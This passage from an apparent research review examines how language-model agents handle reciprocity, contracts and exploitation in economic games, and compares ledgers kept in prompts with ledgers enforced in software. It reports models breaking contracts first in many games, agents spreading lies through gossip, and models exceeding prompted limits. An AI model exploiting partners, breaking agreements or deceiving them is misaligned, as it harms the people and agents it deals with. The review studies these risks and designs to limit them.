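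The models also faced an exploiter that never paid or delivered anything. As customers, they stopped paying in 89.5% to 100% of the games in which the supplier had broken the contract. As suppliers, they stopped delivering in 100% of the corresponding games, but so did a benchmark supplier that would otherwise have kept delivering, because it ran out of money for ingredients. The suppliers' losses are therefore more informative than how often they stopped.

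| Supplier | Average loss to a customer who never pays |
|---|---|
| Stops after the first missed payment | $0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $11.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $19.60 |
| Never means to stop | $28.40 |

The models resisted exploitation more readily than they refrained from exploiting others. Their instructions encouraged this, because a supplier gains by stopping work for a customer who doesn't pay, while a customer loses by making a final payment. The exploiter was also easy to recognize, and one who paid most of what was due would have been a harder test.

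The models took much less than they could have, though. With a customer who always paid, a supplier that delivered nothing would have earned about $145, while an honest one earned $50. The three models earned between $44 and $64. They had no information showing that this customer would always pay, so caution may explain their restraint as well as honesty does.

The story around the game also affected how often the models broke the contract. Sajja and colleagues took one catering game, renamed the food as computing services and multiplied all the prices by 1,000, changes that would make no difference to a ledger. Averaged over both roles and all partners, the share of games in which Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first rose from 32% to 57%, and the share for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58% to 70%.

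### Familiar partners and strangers

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, again with a prompt to maximize their own points. In repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds.

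The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | Nothing | 7% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with a shared history | 59% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, with that partner's history | 32% |
| Longer reputation | The histories of the partner's earlier partners as well | 23% |
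| Mediation | A program that moves for players who let it, under published rules | 70% |
| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on their moves | 80% |

When models met new partners each round, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. A ledger with a very low limit would produce roughly the same behavior. But the models also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history, so a good record seemed not to help an agent and may even have hurt it.

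The comparison is imperfect, however, because the first round was the only one in which agents had no history. The models may have cooperated less later because they had met defectors in the meantime. Still, the reasons they gave fit the pattern, since they occasionally mentioned reciprocity when they kept the same partner but not when partners changed.

Models cooperated less when they were also given the histories of earlier partners, and in the prisoner's dilemma they also cooperated less when they saw more rounds of a stranger's history. A single balance might help, partly because it would be much shorter than any of these histories.

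A short history can't replace a running balance of favors in a long relationship. If Ana sees only the last three rounds and Ben defects every fourth round, she never sees more than one defection at a time. After 40 rounds he is ten favors ahead. This limitation hardly mattered in Tewolde and colleagues' games, which lasted five rounds on average.

The researchers also simulated users continually switching to the models that earned more. Repetition then achieved 99% of the possible gain, and mediation and contracts achieved 100%. Some of the failures under repetition therefore came from weaker models that users would abandon. The simulation couldn't include the reputation arrangements.

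Even models that cooperate about as much as people may respond differently to their partners. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed hundreds of copies of a model on a network and showed each copy only what its neighbors had done in the previous round. Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the results of an earlier experiment with people. On a grid, its copies cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But people differed much more from one another and adjusted differently to their neighbors' behavior.

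### Generous and extortionate partners

A ledger should make an agent treat good and bad partners differently. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five small open-weight models. Each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners and could see the history of the current game. Generous partners were designed to sustain mutual cooperation, while extortionate ones cooperated just often enough to profit from the model's cooperation. The score is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones, so a score of 1 would mean it always cooperated with the generous partners and never with the extortionate ones.

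| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B (average) | Instruction-tuned | −0.03 |

Llama was the easiest to exploit. It cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. These models are far weaker than the ones in the contracting experiment, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but a designer who runs a small model to save money could still get an agent that is this easy to exploit.

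Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem. It often worked out the payoffs for a single round, where defecting always scores higher, and ignored the effect on later rounds. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total, Qwen's score rose from +0.53 to +0.80. It kept cooperating with generous partners and soon stopped cooperating with extortionate ones. The same sentence didn't help Llama.

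Jung and colleagues also showed models a stranger's public image score (cooperative moves minus defections), within a range of −5 to +5. This is the closest any of these experiments came to showing a balance, but an image score doesn't show what the stranger owes, and the models were given no limit to apply to it.

Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. But when reasoning models were told that nobody would record the move, they sometimes defected more against strangers with a score of +5 than against those with +4, possibly because a very good record suggested that a stranger would be easy to exploit.

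### Gossip as a public record

Agents can also keep a record in ordinary language. In Zhu, Lin and colleagues' *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), eight models played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so nobody could repay a favor directly. Without gossip, six models never helped, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. When each receiver could gossip by posting a public comment on the giver's behavior, in one of five tones, the models helped between 60% and 100% of the time. In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 0% to 100%.

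The game had no announced end. When the models did know which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some ordinary chat models kept helping.

When the researchers replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant approval, and several models did worse even then. A bare number in a ledger might fail for the same reason. A prompt that gives a balance of −3 should also specify who owes whom and what the agent should do about it.

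Gossip reduced exploitation but did not cap it. An agent that always refused to help and never posted got less help as more of its refusals became known, but it had already received some by then. In another test, two agents always refused, praised each other and spread lies about everyone else. Most models still earned more than the two liars because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Sen's delivery agents, by contrast, needed an explicit rule about whom to believe. But two liars are a mild test, and a defector can escape bad comments if it is able to return under a new name.

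### Proposals for explicit tracking

*The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (2025), a theoretical paper by Egil Diau, comes close to describing a reciprocity ledger for language-model agents. The agent would recognize each partner, estimate how likely that partner is to return a favor, and track imbalances in their past exchanges to adjust how much it helps. Diau suggests that a simple memory and suitable prompts would be enough, without reinforcement learning. The proposal sets no limit on how large an imbalance can grow, and Diau leaves simulations to future work.

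Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, go further and give equations. An agent compares a partner's average cooperation over the last *k* periods with an expected level. It then turns the difference, *x*, into a response,

response = tanh(κ*x*),

where κ sets how sensitive the agent is. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. With κ = 1, a shortfall of 0.5 produces a response of −0.46, and a shortfall of 2 produces −0.96. The agent responds more strongly to partners it depends on and more weakly to partners it distrusts.

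The formula limits how strongly the agent reacts but doesn't limit its losses. If Ben always gives slightly less than Ana expects, she reacts just as mildly in every period while her losses add up. The average also leaves out anything older than *k* periods, just as a three-round history leaves out earlier rounds.

Pant and Yu ran the equations with 15,625 combinations of settings. Cooperation emerged in 97.5% of the combinations, and agents punished defection in all of them. The equations also matched 43 of 51 points in the history of Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024. These tests check whether the equations behave as intended, but they don't show whether a language model would follow the equations.

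### A ledger in the prompt or in the software

The simplest way to give a model a ledger is to write it into the prompt, such as "Ben owes you three favors. Don't help him again until he returns one." The contracting experiment gives some idea of how well this might work. Sajja and colleagues reran it after adding an instruction not to break the contract first, a reminder that a breach could lose the agent future business, or both. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and suppliers given both additions earned well below the honest benchmark.

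A model that usually obeys a limit on unreturned favors doesn't guarantee its owner a cap. Suppose Ana's agent has a limit of 3 but grants 5% of requests beyond it. If Ben never returns anything and asks 1,000 times, he gets about 53 favors, and he may also learn which excuses work.

The alternative is to keep the ledger in the software that carries out the model's decisions. When the model decides to help Ben, the software first checks the balance. If Ben already owes three favors, the software blocks the action. Otherwise it allows the action and adds one to the balance. It can also limit selfishness by blocking new requests to Ben once Ana's agent owes him three favors.

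| | Ledger in the prompt | Ledger in the software |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | The model may help anyway | The software blocks the favor |
| In an emergency | The model can make an exception | Someone has to write a rule or approve the exception |
| Favors that are hard to value | The model can estimate, but partners can mislead it | The software needs a fixed measure |
| Repaying a debt | The model may refuse | The software can make payments but can't ensure good work |

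Repayment is the hardest part to enforce. Software can stop an agent from going further into debt, but it can't make the agent do a careful job for a partner it owes. Repayment in money is easier to enforce. If the software had set aside the final catering payment before the last delivery and released it when the food arrived, the customer couldn't have kept both the food and the money.

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, mediators and contracts both produced more cooperation than repetition alone. The game itself carried out the mediator's moves and the contract's payments, so enforcement may explain part of the gain. But the models also proposed the rules and voted on them, and contracts changed the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. Enforcement also did nothing for models that didn't opt in, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to let the mediator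 move for them.

Owners have less reason to limit what their own agents take than to limit what others take from them. Sajja and colleagues warn that owners may even encourage their agents to break contracts for profit. A limit on selfishness is therefore more dependable if a marketplace or another third party runs the software for both sides.

A designer could use both kinds of ledger, with the software enforcing a generous outer limit and the prompt showing the current balance so that the model could use judgment within that limit. In the favor-trading experiment by Degan and colleagues, displaying the balance made more people behave like ledger-keepers, but whether it has the same effect on models is unknown.

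A fairly simple test of this would have the same model play with only a history, with a displayed balance, with a balance and a written limit, and with an enforced limit. Its partners should include one that never helps, to measure exploitability, and one that always helps, to measure selfishness. The games should be long enough for small imbalances to add up, and some should have a known last round.
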